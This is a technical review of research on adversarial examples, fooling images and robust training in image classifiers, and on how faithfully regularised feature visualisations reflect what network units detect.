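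The two enlargement experiments may conflict because the classifiers learn differently. Copying a pixel creates directions in which the training images never vary, such as brightening one copy while darkening the other. A regularised SVM gives these directions no weight. A network starts with random weights in every direction, and training may do little to remove those that don't affect its answers on the training images. Its decision boundary would then stay tilted without any loss of accuracy. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found very different gradient sizes on training and test images, and suggested that away from the training data, gradients may revert to their behaviour before training.

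On this reading, having many dimensions and a linear response makes a classifier vulnerable only if it also puts weight on directions in which real images hardly vary. The SVM is not vulnerable on the half-black and half-white images because it puts its weight on the one direction that separates the classes.

### A test for fooling images

Most of these measurements start from photographs and cover much shorter distances than activation maximisation does. The test closest to activation maximisation is the one-step method that Goodfellow and colleagues used to make CIFAR-10 fooling images from noise. They warned that it might work less well with more classes, because the step could also raise another class's score. The test counts any probability above 50% as a success, so it doesn't measure how close a single step can get to the activation that a full search reaches.

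A better measurement would follow a complete search on a large ImageNet network. Researchers would multiply the gradient at the starting image by the total change in each pixel, add up the results, and compare this predicted rise in activation with the actual one. If the actual rise was 100 and the predicted rise was 90, the linear view would explain most of the response. If the predicted rise was 5, the image would have come from many different gradients, and the linear view would explain little beyond the first steps. Taking a single large step along the first gradient, with pixel values clipped to the valid range, would also show whether that gradient already contains the static.

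Even a prediction of 90 would not prove that linearity causes the static. To test that, researchers would need to train networks whose gradients are similar in size but differ in how steady they are on both noise and photographs. If linearity is the cause, the networks with steadier gradients should produce more static and more extreme activations. Existing robust networks are unsuitable for this comparison because robust training changes the gradient's size and patterns as well as its steadiness.

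## Whether robust training makes optimised images natural

If adversarial examples and fooling images share a cause, optimising an image on a network that resists adversarial examples should also give different results. Robust training makes this testable because it changes the network without changing how the image is optimised.

### Training against the worst change

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over labelled photographs. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes robust training as a min-max problem, in which the highest loss an attacker can cause replaces each photograph's own loss:

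minimise over θ: E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

θ stands for the network's weights, L for the loss, y for the correct label, δ for any change to the photograph x within a fixed limit, and E for the average over the training data. For each batch of photographs, the program first runs an attack called projected gradient descent. It holds the weights fixed and alters each photograph in several gradient steps that raise the loss, bringing the change back within the limit after each step. The program then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered photographs.

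As in the linear argument, the worst change to a linear classifier's input shifts its output by ε · m · n, where m · n is the sum of the absolute weights. Robust training therefore penalises every weight, so using an input helps only if it separates the classes by more than the attacker can move it.

In the earlier two-number example, only coarse brightness still indicated the right class under attack, so the best robust classifier gives fine detail a weight of zero. A search on that classifier changes only coarse brightness, whereas a search on the ordinary classifier mostly changed fine detail.

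Goodfellow and colleagues saw a similar change in 2014 in the maxout network they had trained on fast gradient sign examples. They describe its weights as "significantly more localized and interpretable" than an ordinary network's. The image that most excites a first-layer unit is a picture of its weights, so this was also an early result about optimised images. But they only compared pictures of the weights side by side and did not measure the difference.

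### Recognisable objects without a regulariser

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) showed the effect clearly on whole images, using larger robust networks. When they altered an image until such a network misclassified it, the image took on visible features of the wrong class. They argued that robust networks learn different features from ordinary ones, and proved that in a simple setting robustness lowers accuracy.

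Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that a robust network's activations are approximately invertible: an image optimised to reproduce a photograph's activations roughly resembles the photograph. Ilyas and colleagues had found that this is not true of an ordinary network. Optimising an image to raise a single activation in the robust network also changed the image in a consistent, meaningful way, such as by adding stripes to an object. The effect therefore extends to hidden units as well as class outputs.

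Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) generated pictures by plain gradient ascent in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They trained ResNet-50 networks to withstand L2 changes of up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, 3.5 on Restricted ImageNet and 3 on the full ImageNet. A change of 3 spread evenly over an ImageNet picture shifts each pixel value by about two brightness steps.

To generate a picture of a class, they started from a random image with roughly the average colours and layout of that class, then took 60 gradient steps towards the class. On ImageNet, the image could move up to 40 from the start in L2 distance, or about 26 brightness steps per value, which is 13 times as far as the attacks used in training. The randomly selected samples they published still show recognisable animals and objects, so the benefit of robust training extends well beyond the changes it covers.

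They measured quality with the Inception Score, which rates images by how confidently a separate classifier labels them and how varied the labels are. Higher scores are better. The table compares their images with real photographs and with images from two generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from photographs.

| Source of images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
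|---|---|---|
| Real training photographs | 11.2 | 331.9 |
| BigGAN | 9.2 | 233.1 |
| WGAN-GP | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| Gradient ascent on a robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 |

The ImageNet score overstates the quality of the images. Santurkar and colleagues note that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer between networks, so the classifier that computes the score is likely to be overconfident about them. The images did much worse than BigGAN's on the Fréchet Inception Distance (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better), which compares the statistics of generated and real images.

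Two other details limit what the pictures show about the network. The ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate, so a network can produce good pictures without being a good classifier. Another network, trained to tell horses from zebras and robust to L-infinity changes, apparently associated "horse" with blue sky. Turning a zebra into a horse failed because the search changed what the network relied on instead of the animal.

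### Starting from static

The starting images in those experiments already had plausible colours and little fine detail. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli instead started from random noise, using 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. They followed the gradient until the network gave the target class a probability above 90%. Almost all the results still looked like noise, even for most of the robust networks.

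A network that classified 43% of photographs correctly under L-infinity attacks of up to 8/255 produced nothing recognisable. A network at 60% produced a recognisable dog and horse, and one at 71% produced a recognisable dog, horse and deer.

Salvatore and colleagues also measured how many directions each class's images varied in. Images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions for an ordinary network and 250 for the most robust ones, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. The recognisable images came from the classes that varied in the fewest directions, between 80 and 307. On ImageNet, images from classes with fewer directions contained textures and parts of objects.

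Some of this noise is left over from the start. An ordinary network reaches 90% after the search has barely changed the image, so the result is still mostly the original static, which varies in every direction. For the classes with the fewest dimensions, the search moved a squared distance of about 600, compared with about 512 between two random images, so it must have replaced nearly all the static. Robust training makes the search change the image more, but only the most robust networks make it remove the starting noise.

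### Other ways to make a network robust

The recognisable images could be an accident of training on adversarial examples. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomised smoothing, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the image:

f̂(x) = E[f(x + noise)]

The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Averaging guarantees that no attack within a certain L2 distance can change the label. With two classes, a σ of 0.5 and a probability of 90% for the top class, that distance is 0.64. Spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, this is less than half a brightness step per value.

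Kaur and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet photographs, with no adversarial examples. They then optimised images towards a target class, averaging each gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image. After 300 steps the images resembled the target class, whereas the same search on an ordinary network made the picture grainier. They called this property perceptually aligned gradients. The images often lacked overall coherence, and one solar dish was made of several overlapping dishes. The search tended to produce one complete object when the noise level, σ, was 1, but scattered pieces of the object across the frame when σ was 0.25.

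This makes it unlikely that adversarial training is the only kind of training with this effect. But averaging over noise also directly smooths the gradient, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether robustness or smoothness produced the objects.

### Robustness away from the data

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) proposed a more specific cause in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. They assume that photographs lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all images. A small change along this surface gives another plausible photograph, while a change at right angles to it gives something unnatural. They suggest that gradients look meaningful when a network is much less sensitive to changes off the surface than to changes along it.

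For slight random noise, the average squared change in the output is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. Srinivas and colleagues proved that, in the limit of small noise, the share of this change caused by off-manifold noise equals the share of the squared gradient that lies off the manifold. For example, if the gradient has length 3 along the manifold and 4 at right angles to it, both shares are 16/25, or 64%. If robust training cuts the 4 to 1, both fall to 10%. The result is close to a restatement of the proportionality, so the explanation depends on whether robust training shrinks the off-manifold part of the gradient more than the part along the manifold.

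They give a plausible reason why robust training should make optimised images look natural. A penalty on large gradients applies equally in every direction, but the network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell photographs apart. Sensitivity off the manifold doesn't improve training accuracy, so the network can lose it without becoming less accurate on the training data. This would undo the tilt that Tanay and Griffin described.

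To test the idea, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, randomised smoothing or adversarial training, each at many strengths. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. Ordinary networks were more sensitive to noise off the manifold than along it. As the training became stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell while sensitivity along the manifold stayed about the same. Very strong training reduced both, along with accuracy.

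They also compared each network's gradient at a photograph with the direction in which a diffusion model would change the photograph to make it more probable for its class. The resemblance rose with robustness up to an intermediate level and then declined, so more robustness does not always give more meaningful gradients.

Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training has this effect, and that the diffusion model is only a stand-in for an ideal classifier. Their measure of resemblance also uses AlexNet's activations, and AlexNet is easy to fool. Later research has nevertheless adopted the explanation. For example, *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) relies on robust networks because their gradients tend to follow the manifold.

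*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* gives a complementary reason. Ordinary training leaves a classifier's gradients largely unconstrained, but in robust training the loss depends directly on those gradients because the attacks follow them.

### Do recognisable gradients make a network robust?

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tried the reverse experiment. They trained networks on unaltered photographs with an extra penalty whenever the input gradient for a class pointed away from a chosen target direction. The simplest targets pointed from the photograph towards one fixed picture of the class, or towards the average of all its pictures. A more principled target came from a diffusion model:

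gradient of log p(y|x) = gradient of log p(x|y) − gradient of log p(x)

The table shows accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | No attack | L2 change up to 0.5 | L-infinity change up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradients aimed at one picture per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients aimed at the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Gradients matched to a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
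| Robust training against L2 changes | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Robust training against L-infinity changes | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Aligning the gradients gave most of the L2 robustness of adversarial training. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, aligning them with targets from a diffusion model worked better than adversarial training, with 66% accuracy under L2 attack compared with 46%. A heavier penalty on misalignment made the changes more recognisable and the network more robust.

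The crude targets are informative because a gradient aimed at a single arbitrary picture hardly describes a class. But such a gradient is the difference between two photographs, which contains much less noise than an ordinary network's gradient. The gain may come from reducing noise or making the gradient steadier, rather than from teaching the network what people see.

A later defence showed that recognisable gradients do not guarantee robustness. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed that a model will be robust if its adversarial examples usually look meaningful to people. They gave a ResNet-152 several noisy copies of each picture at once, at resolutions from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4, and combined predictions from many of its layers. Images optimised on this model showed the target class. The paper reported that, without adversarial training, the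 model reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under a standard set of L-infinity attacks of up to 8/255.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found far less robustness. The publicly available CIFAR-10 version had 62% accuracy under the standard attacks, but the defence's random noise and its rule for combining predictions made the gradient a poor guide for attackers. Zhang and colleagues instead attacked a version that averaged the predictions, and they computed each gradient over many random copies. When they used the resulting images against the real defence, accuracy fell to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

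Zhang and colleagues' first version also had a bug. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that it let some changes reach 160/255, twenty times the limit. The figures of 11% and 14% come from the corrected version. Fort also noted that attacks within the limit often look meaningful to people. Zhang and colleagues agree that some do but say that others do not. They point out that ME-Net, an earlier defence, also had interpretable gradients but little robustness.

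The design of the network may explain the mismatch. The gradient that passes back through a 4 by 4 pixel copy of the picture can only change the picture in blocks of about 8 by 8 pixels, so part of the gradient will be coarse whatever the network has learned. Ganz and colleagues instead changed what their networks learned, and those networks have no random noise or combining rule that could mislead an attack.

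### Natural images from an ordinary network

The strongest evidence against a simple link with robustness comes from networks without robust training. Fort and Whitaker (*Direct Ascent Synthesis*, 2025) used ordinary CLIP models to generate images from captions. They represented each image as a sum of pictures at every resolution from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224, each enlarged to full size, and optimised all of them at once. After only 100 steps, the results included recognisable volcanoes, city streets and national flags.

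To see why the sum helps, suppose each pixel's gradient is a random +1 or −1, plus a constant 0.01 that favours a brighter picture. The constant is too small to notice in any single pixel, but the 1 by 1 picture adds up the gradients of all 50,176 pixels. The random parts mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of 224, while the constants add up to 502. Each step therefore changes the overall brightness hundreds of times more than it changes one pixel. The sum is a form of preconditioning, like the Fourier method in *Feature Visualization*, so every fooling image remains available, but the search no longer moves directly towards one.

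Salvatore and colleagues ran plain gradient ascent from noise on a CLIP model of the same design, ViT-B/32. The images for both "a photo of a bedroom" and a caption of random letters looked like static. The large difference between these images and Fort and Whitaker's evidently comes from the search method.

However, Fort and Whitaker changed more than the description of the image. At each step they averaged the gradient over 32 copies of the image, each randomly shifted by up to 56 pixels and with noise added, and they usually combined three CLIP models. They found that neither the resolutions nor the random changes were enough alone. Kaur and colleagues also averaged over noise to make a classifier robust, so Fort and Whitaker were optimising a smoothed version of CLIP, although its weights were those of an ordinary network.

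The evidence that the images look natural consists mainly of examples. Fort and Whitaker also report that the balance of coarse and fine detail matched that of photographs, but a sum that favours coarse changes would tend to produce this balance anyway. Quality varied between runs, and some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) adopts the method because images from an unconstrained search transfer poorly to other models.

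### How the four explanations fared

The linear view correctly predicted that changing one phenomenon would change the other. For exactly linear models, it also explains why robust training removes weights on weak, scattered patterns. There is less support for its proposed remedy of making networks less linear, because robust networks turned out to be more linear near photographs.

The simplest version of the view based on p(x) implies that robust training would not help, because a robust classifier still has no model of which images are likely. The pictures by Santurkar and colleagues contradict this. A weaker version, in which robust training indirectly teaches the network something about p(x), could still be true. It fits the findings that robust gradients resemble those of a diffusion model and that most robust networks still accept static. Fort and Whitaker's results are good evidence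 for the related claim that the search overemphasises fine detail.

If non-robust features cause the static, removing them should leave patterns that people recognise, at some cost in accuracy. Both effects occurred, but Tsipras and colleagues had observed the recognisable changes a year before Ilyas and colleagues published their theory, so the theory partly explained a known result. Fort and Whitaker's images are compatible with the theory, because an ordinary network can use both robust and non-robust features, and a different search can favour the visible ones.

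The superposition view predicts cleaner images if robust training reduces interference, as it seems to do in small networks. None of these studies measured interference in the optimised images. Fort and Whitaker's method avoided static without changing the overlaps between CLIP's features, so even if interference is the cause, it does not make static inevitable.

### Separating a shared cause from smoother gradients

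Robust training makes gradients vary less from pixel to pixel and change less as the image changes. Either effect could make gradient ascent produce more natural-looking images, even if just as much noise could still excite or fool the network.

A search without gradients could distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could run SPOOF, the random pixel search that Gupta and colleagues used, on ordinary and robust versions of ResNet-50, with the same number of attempts on each. Robust networks tend to be less confident about everything, so researchers would have to compare each network's score for static with its score for real photographs. If static scored as high by this measure on the robust network as on the ordinary one, robust training would only have changed where the gradient leads. If static scored much lower, even in long searches, robust training would have removed many of the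 fooling images themselves.

That result would still leave open whether robustness or smoothness had removed them. A second experiment would train networks of the same design and accuracy whose gradients are equally smooth but differ in size, because larger gradients make even a smooth network easier to fool. Researchers would test each network's robustness with attacks designed for it, run the same plain gradient ascent from static on every network, and ask people to name the objects in the resulting images. If vulnerability to attack and unnatural images share a cause, the networks that are harder to fool should produce more recognisable images and give static lower scores. If smoothness matters instead, the images should be equally recognisable across the networks.

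## Whether cleaned-up images show what a unit detects

Published feature visualisations contain little static because researchers suppress it during the search. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the activation and looks for the image x with the highest value of

a(x) − λR(x)

The penalty R is large for images with some unwanted property, and λ sets its weight. Suppose an image of static has an activation of 50 and a penalty of 100, while a cleaner image has an activation of 30 and a penalty of 10. With λ at 0.3, the static scores 20 and the cleaner image 27. The search therefore selects the cleaner image, although the unit responds to it less.

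### From pixel penalties to learned generators

Yosinski and colleagues applied their regularisers as an operation r after every step:

x ← r(x + η · ∂a/∂x)

The weakest of these, L2 decay, multiplies every pixel value, measured from the dataset average, by a number slightly below 1. It assumes only that natural images rarely contain extreme pixels. For an exactly linear unit, the image settles into a scaled copy of the gradient. L2 decay therefore limits the strength of the static but doesn't change its pattern.

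Blurring relies on the assumption that natural images are mostly smooth. If each step adds 1 to the strength of a fine wave and of a broad one, and the blur then keeps 50% of the fine wave and 99% of the broad one, the fine wave settles at a strength of 1 and the broad wave at 99. Penalising total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, has a similar effect. The row 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. *Feature Visualization* points out that both methods also weaken real edges, and that a bilateral filter, which smooths a picture but preserves its edges, is only slightly better.

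Another approach randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image before each step, so that the search maximises the average activation over many versions. This assumes that small movements don't change what matters in a picture. A broad shape hardly changes when it moves by one pixel. But if a unit's weights alternate between 1 and −1 along a row, a matching pattern excites it strongly, while shifting that pattern by one pixel reverses every contribution, so the average activation is about zero.

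Nguyen and colleagues went further in 2016 by using a generator, a network G that has learned to turn a list of numbers z into a realistic picture. The search raises a(G(z)) by changing z rather than the pixels, so it can reach only pictures that G can produce. *Feature Visualization* says that learned priors such as G give the most photorealistic results, but warns that it may be unclear which parts came from the network under study. For instance, if G always draws dogs with eyes, a unit that detects only fur may appear to detect whole faces.

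Researchers judged most of these methods by looking at the pictures. Later methods came with more measurements.

### Fixing the amount of fine detail

*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACO, which needs no generator. Like Fourier preconditioning, MACO describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (which determines where its peaks fall). It sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet photographs and changes only the phases during the search. An image can then have no more fine detail than an average photograph, but the detail can form any pattern. Fel and colleagues chose this constraint because people recognise objects mainly from phase.

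They needed it because Fourier preconditioning alone did not work on newer networks. On a vision transformer, preconditioning produced images with far more fine detail than photographs have.

Six other classifiers recognised the intended class in 48% to 97% of the MACO images, depending on the pair of networks, compared with 20% to 64% of the images made with Fourier preconditioning. Fooling images also transfer between networks, so these results don't prove that the MACO images show what people would call the object.

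Fel and colleagues also measured how making images more realistic affected a unit's response. On FlexiViT, a vision transformer, images made with fixed magnitudes alone had an average logit of 11.7. Adding random noise and random crops during the search made the images more like photographs, improving the Fréchet Inception Distance from 325 to 208, but the average logit fell to 5.1, meaning the unit responded less than half as strongly. Fel and colleagues warn that a visualisation may need to look unnatural to reveal spurious features that the network relies on.

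### Copying the statistics of photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of chosen reference photographs, rather than maximising the unit's activation. For a class output, the references are random training photographs of the class. For a hidden unit, they are the patches of training photographs that excite it most.

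VITAL compares activations by rank. Suppose a channel has the values 5, 0 and 3 at three positions in the image, and 1, 4 and 0 in a reference photograph. The method pairs 5 with 4, 3 with 1 and 0 with 0, then reduces the squared differences. If the image contained ten copies of an ear, the ear channel would have high values at too many positions, and the method would remove some of the copies.

This could also copy background that often appears with the feature, such as grass around a bird's beak. For hidden units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much that activation contributes to the unit's response.

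Görgün and colleagues had ResNet-50 classify visualisations of its own classes, and then had CLIP classify the same images.

| Images | Correct according to ResNet-50 | Correct according to CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier preconditioning | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion, which maximises the class score and also matches activation statistics | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
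| Real photographs | Not applicable | 69.1% |

ResNet-50 misclassified most of the MACO images, which is odd because the search had maximised the logit of the right class. Görgün and colleagues suggest that the images contain irrelevant features that mislead the network. But in tests by Fel and colleagues, other classifiers recognised at least 82% of the MACO images made on a different ResNet. MACO's results evidently depend heavily on the settings.

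VITAL also did best on all three tasks in a study where 58 people rated how well pictures matched a class name, compared pictures of hidden units with photographs that excite those units, and described pictures in their own words. The comparison with photographs favours VITAL, because it had imitated such photographs. More seriously, a real photograph of the class would meet VITAL's objective almost perfectly, so it isn't clear how much the optimised image adds to the photographs it copies.

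Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that every penalty contains a hidden assumption about p(x), the probability of an image. Maximising the activation a(x) minus the penalty λR(x) is the same as maximising e^(a(x)) · e^(−λR(x)), where the second factor takes the place of p(x). The total variation penalty, for example, implies that a blank image is the most natural.

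They also object to looking for a single best image. If 150,528 numbers each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable point is zero, yet nearly every sample lies about 388 away from it. The best point can be very unlike a typical one. Their method, EnergyDPS, therefore draws samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x) · e^(βa(x))

where a diffusion model supplies p(x) and β controls how much the activation counts. For example, suppose 99% of images have an activation of 2 and 1% have an activation of 5. When β is 1, the rarer kind makes up 17% of the samples. When β is 2, it makes up 80%. In practice the program adds a push along the activation's gradient each time the diffusion model removes some noise.

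Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 features of DINOv3, found with a variant of the sparse autoencoder. Four people scored each set of images from 1 to 4 for how clearly the images shared a meaning, without knowing which method had made them. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92, and their images activated the features to a similar degree. This is good evidence that EnergyDPS's images are clearer, but clear images can still be misleading, and Zhou and colleagues accept that their prior may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

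### Artefacts or evidence?

Some researchers regard the suppressed patterns as artefacts. *Feature Visualization* compares them to cheating, because they activate a unit in ways that don't happen in real life. The best argument for this view is that people usually want to know how a network handles photographs. If two units responded identically to every photograph but differently to static, the difference would not affect how the network classifies photographs.

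On this view a cleaned-up image is also better than a photograph, because it separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose optimised image showed eyes and curved edges, like the top of a dog's head. When the search had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, and the images mostly had the texture of fur in common. The photographs that excited the unit included one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

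The opposing view is that the static is part of what drives the unit, so removing it makes the network's vision seem more human than it is. In the relabelling experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, a network trained on tiny changes made by following another network's gradient could then classify real photographs. Faint versions of such patterns must therefore occur in photographs and influence how the network labels them. The patterns in optimised images are unnatural only because they are so strong.

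Researchers also tend to adjust the regulariser until the pictures make sense. This would favour readable pictures even if the unit relied mainly on patterns people can't read. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, say the technique is as much art and engineering as science, and ask whether the features that matter might be imperceptible.

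The choice of regulariser can affect conclusions about whole networks. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) optimised images in the Fourier basis with random transformations. They attribute the repeated ladybirds in MobileNet's images to the network's reliance on local features, and the vaguer images from ViT-B/16 to its attention across the whole image. But Fel and colleagues had found that a similar method worked badly on a vision transformer, so the vagueness may partly come from the method.

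There is a convincing case that static is an artefact when it is stronger than in any photograph. But this doesn't justify removing all fine, noise-like detail, since some of it helps networks classify real photographs. Researchers have separately tested whether cleaned-up images still provide enough information about a unit by asking people to predict its responses.

### Can people predict a unit's response?

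Borowski and colleagues showed people reference images for a channel of InceptionV1, then asked them which of two new photographs would excite the channel more. Each person saw optimised images made with the method from *Feature Visualization* on some trials, and the photographs that excited the channel most on others. To make the task as easy as possible, the researchers paired a new photograph that activated the channel very strongly with one that activated it very weakly.

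With optimised images, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time. With photographs, they reached 92% and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. Without any reference images, their accuracy was close to chance. A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking. When they saw a single reference image, accuracy was about 64% for optimised images and 73% for photographs. Experts did no better than other people, and people did only slightly better on channels chosen for their clear visualisations than on random ones.

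Cleaned-up images therefore contain useful information, but less than a few well-chosen photographs. The photographs have an advantage because the test images are also photographs that excite the channel, so people can match them by general appearance. People may choose correctly without knowing which part of the picture caused the response.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people could tell what causes a channel to activate. They took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square hiding a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the channel more. If optimised images isolate the causes of activation, they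 should help people most on this kind of task.

The experiment used 50 online participants for each kind of reference image. Accuracy was 67% with optimised images, between 66% and 67% with photographs and other references, and 60% with no references. Simply choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible gave 63%. The first two authors also took the test and did only slightly better than the participants.

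This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that optimised images are better at isolating causes. It doesn't show that they are useless, because the task limited how much any method could help. The squares had a fixed size, and for some photographs the two copies produced similar activations. People did better when the difference in activation was larger.

Fel and colleagues repeated the task with 174 people and the class outputs of three networks. People made significantly better predictions with MACO images than with images from Fourier preconditioning, which gave no significant advantage over seeing no references. Better regularisation can therefore make images more informative as well as more attractive. But the study didn't include photographs as references, so it doesn't show whether MACO images now help people more than photographs do.

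### What people can read in raw fooling images

Cleaning up the raw images may remove information that people can use. Zhou and Firestone gave people a class name, five photographs of the class and eight evolved images that looked like static. People chose the image that matched the class 29% of the time, when guessing would give 12.5%. On close inspection, some of the images contain a small object, often near the centre.

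The agreement sounds greater in Zhou and Firestone's own summary because they counted how many people beat chance. In the test with 48 images and 48 labels, 88% of participants did. But Dujmović and colleagues point out that two matches out of 48 were enough to count as beating chance, and that half of the people with exactly one match were counted too. Someone guessing at random has a 26% chance of at least two matches and a 37% chance of exactly one, so about 45% of participants would have passed by guessing. None of the 335 people in the two versions of this test matched the network on half or more of the images.

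For each of ten classes, Dujmović and colleagues also picked the most and the least recognisable of five fooling images from the 2014 searches. People choosing from four labels did much better than chance on the most recognisable images and worse than chance on the least recognisable, although the network had labelled both kinds with high confidence.

This difference between images of the same class is a reason for caution in feature visualisation, where researchers often run a search several times and publish the clearest result. That image shows one pattern that excites the unit, but the pattern may not be necessary to excite it.

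### Visualisations that show arbitrary pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a feature visualisation can be completely unrelated to how a unit responds to photographs. They built a circuit whose output unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualisation shows a doughnut.

The circuit contains a feather unit F, a doughnut unit D and a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from a visualisation search. Two further units compute

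B = ReLU(D − kE) and C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number, and A is their sum. Suppose F is 8 and D is 5. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals 8, the feather response. During a visualisation, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals 5, the doughnut response. The gradient then passes only through D, and the search draws a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues put such circuits on every class output of InceptionV1. They could swap the outputs' visualisations or make them show the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In ResNet-50 they used a simpler method, adding units that stay at zero for every training photograph but switch on at the much higher activations that visualisations reach. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and accuracy didn't change.

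These results show that an auditor couldn't rely on visualisations of a network that someone else had built. They don't show that visualisations of ordinary networks are wrong, because someone has to alter the network to get these results.

Geirhos and colleagues checked whether visualisations of a class activate the same units in an unaltered InceptionV1 as photographs of that class do. In each layer, they measured how similar the two patterns of activation were, on a scale where two photographs of the same class would score 1 and photographs of different classes would score 0. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the visualisations scored close to 0, so a visualisation of a cat was about as similar to photographs of pizzas as to photographs of cats. The score rose only in the last third.

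This supports the view that even cleaned-up images excite a unit by an unusual route through the network. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a drawing of a cat also differs from a photograph in texture. The low scores in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects, are harder to dismiss. However, passing the check would prove little, since VITAL would probably score well just by copying activations from photographs.

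Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit that holds even if the search finds the images that activate a unit most and least. Without strong further assumptions about the unit, no method that uses those images and their activations to predict its response to every other image is guaranteed to do better than always guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest activations. Knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network, or that it is piecewise linear, doesn't help.

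Optimised images can fail to distinguish even exactly linear units. With two pixels between 0 and 1, the units 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both have their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their visualisations are identical. But for the image (1, 0), the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. As in the linear argument, the optimised image shows only the sign of each weight.

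The theorem rules out a guarantee for all images and all units of a given kind. The 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues measured shows that visualisations can still help in practice. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always alongside other methods, such as showing photographs that excite the unit.

### What would count as a faithful visualisation?

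A visualisation can accurately show how a unit responds to photographs without showing how it responds to every possible image. The obvious test of a claim about photographs is whether the visualisation helps people predict the unit's responses to new photographs, including partly hidden ones. It should help more than the photographs that activate the unit most strongly, since those are easy to find. The test should also include photographs that activate the unit moderately, because a visualisation that only helps people distinguish the extremes reveals little about the responses in between.

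Researchers should also test whether the detail a regulariser removes matters to the unit. They could remove the same kind of fine detail from real photographs, measure how much the unit's activation falls, and compare this with the effect of removing an equal amount of other detail. A large fall would mean that the cleaned-up image leaves out part of what the unit detects, while a very small one would mean that the regulariser removed little that mattered for photographs. Publishing the unit's activation for the raw image, the cleaned-up image and typical photographs would at least show how much cleaning reduces it.

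The most demanding test would use a network known to rely on a particular feature. Researchers could add a faint, noise-like pattern to every training photograph of one class, then confirm that the trained network's output for that class depends on it. Blurring would tend to erase the pattern, and a generator trained on ordinary photographs might be unable to draw it. A method would fail the test if its image left out the pattern, even if it was a beautiful picture of the object.
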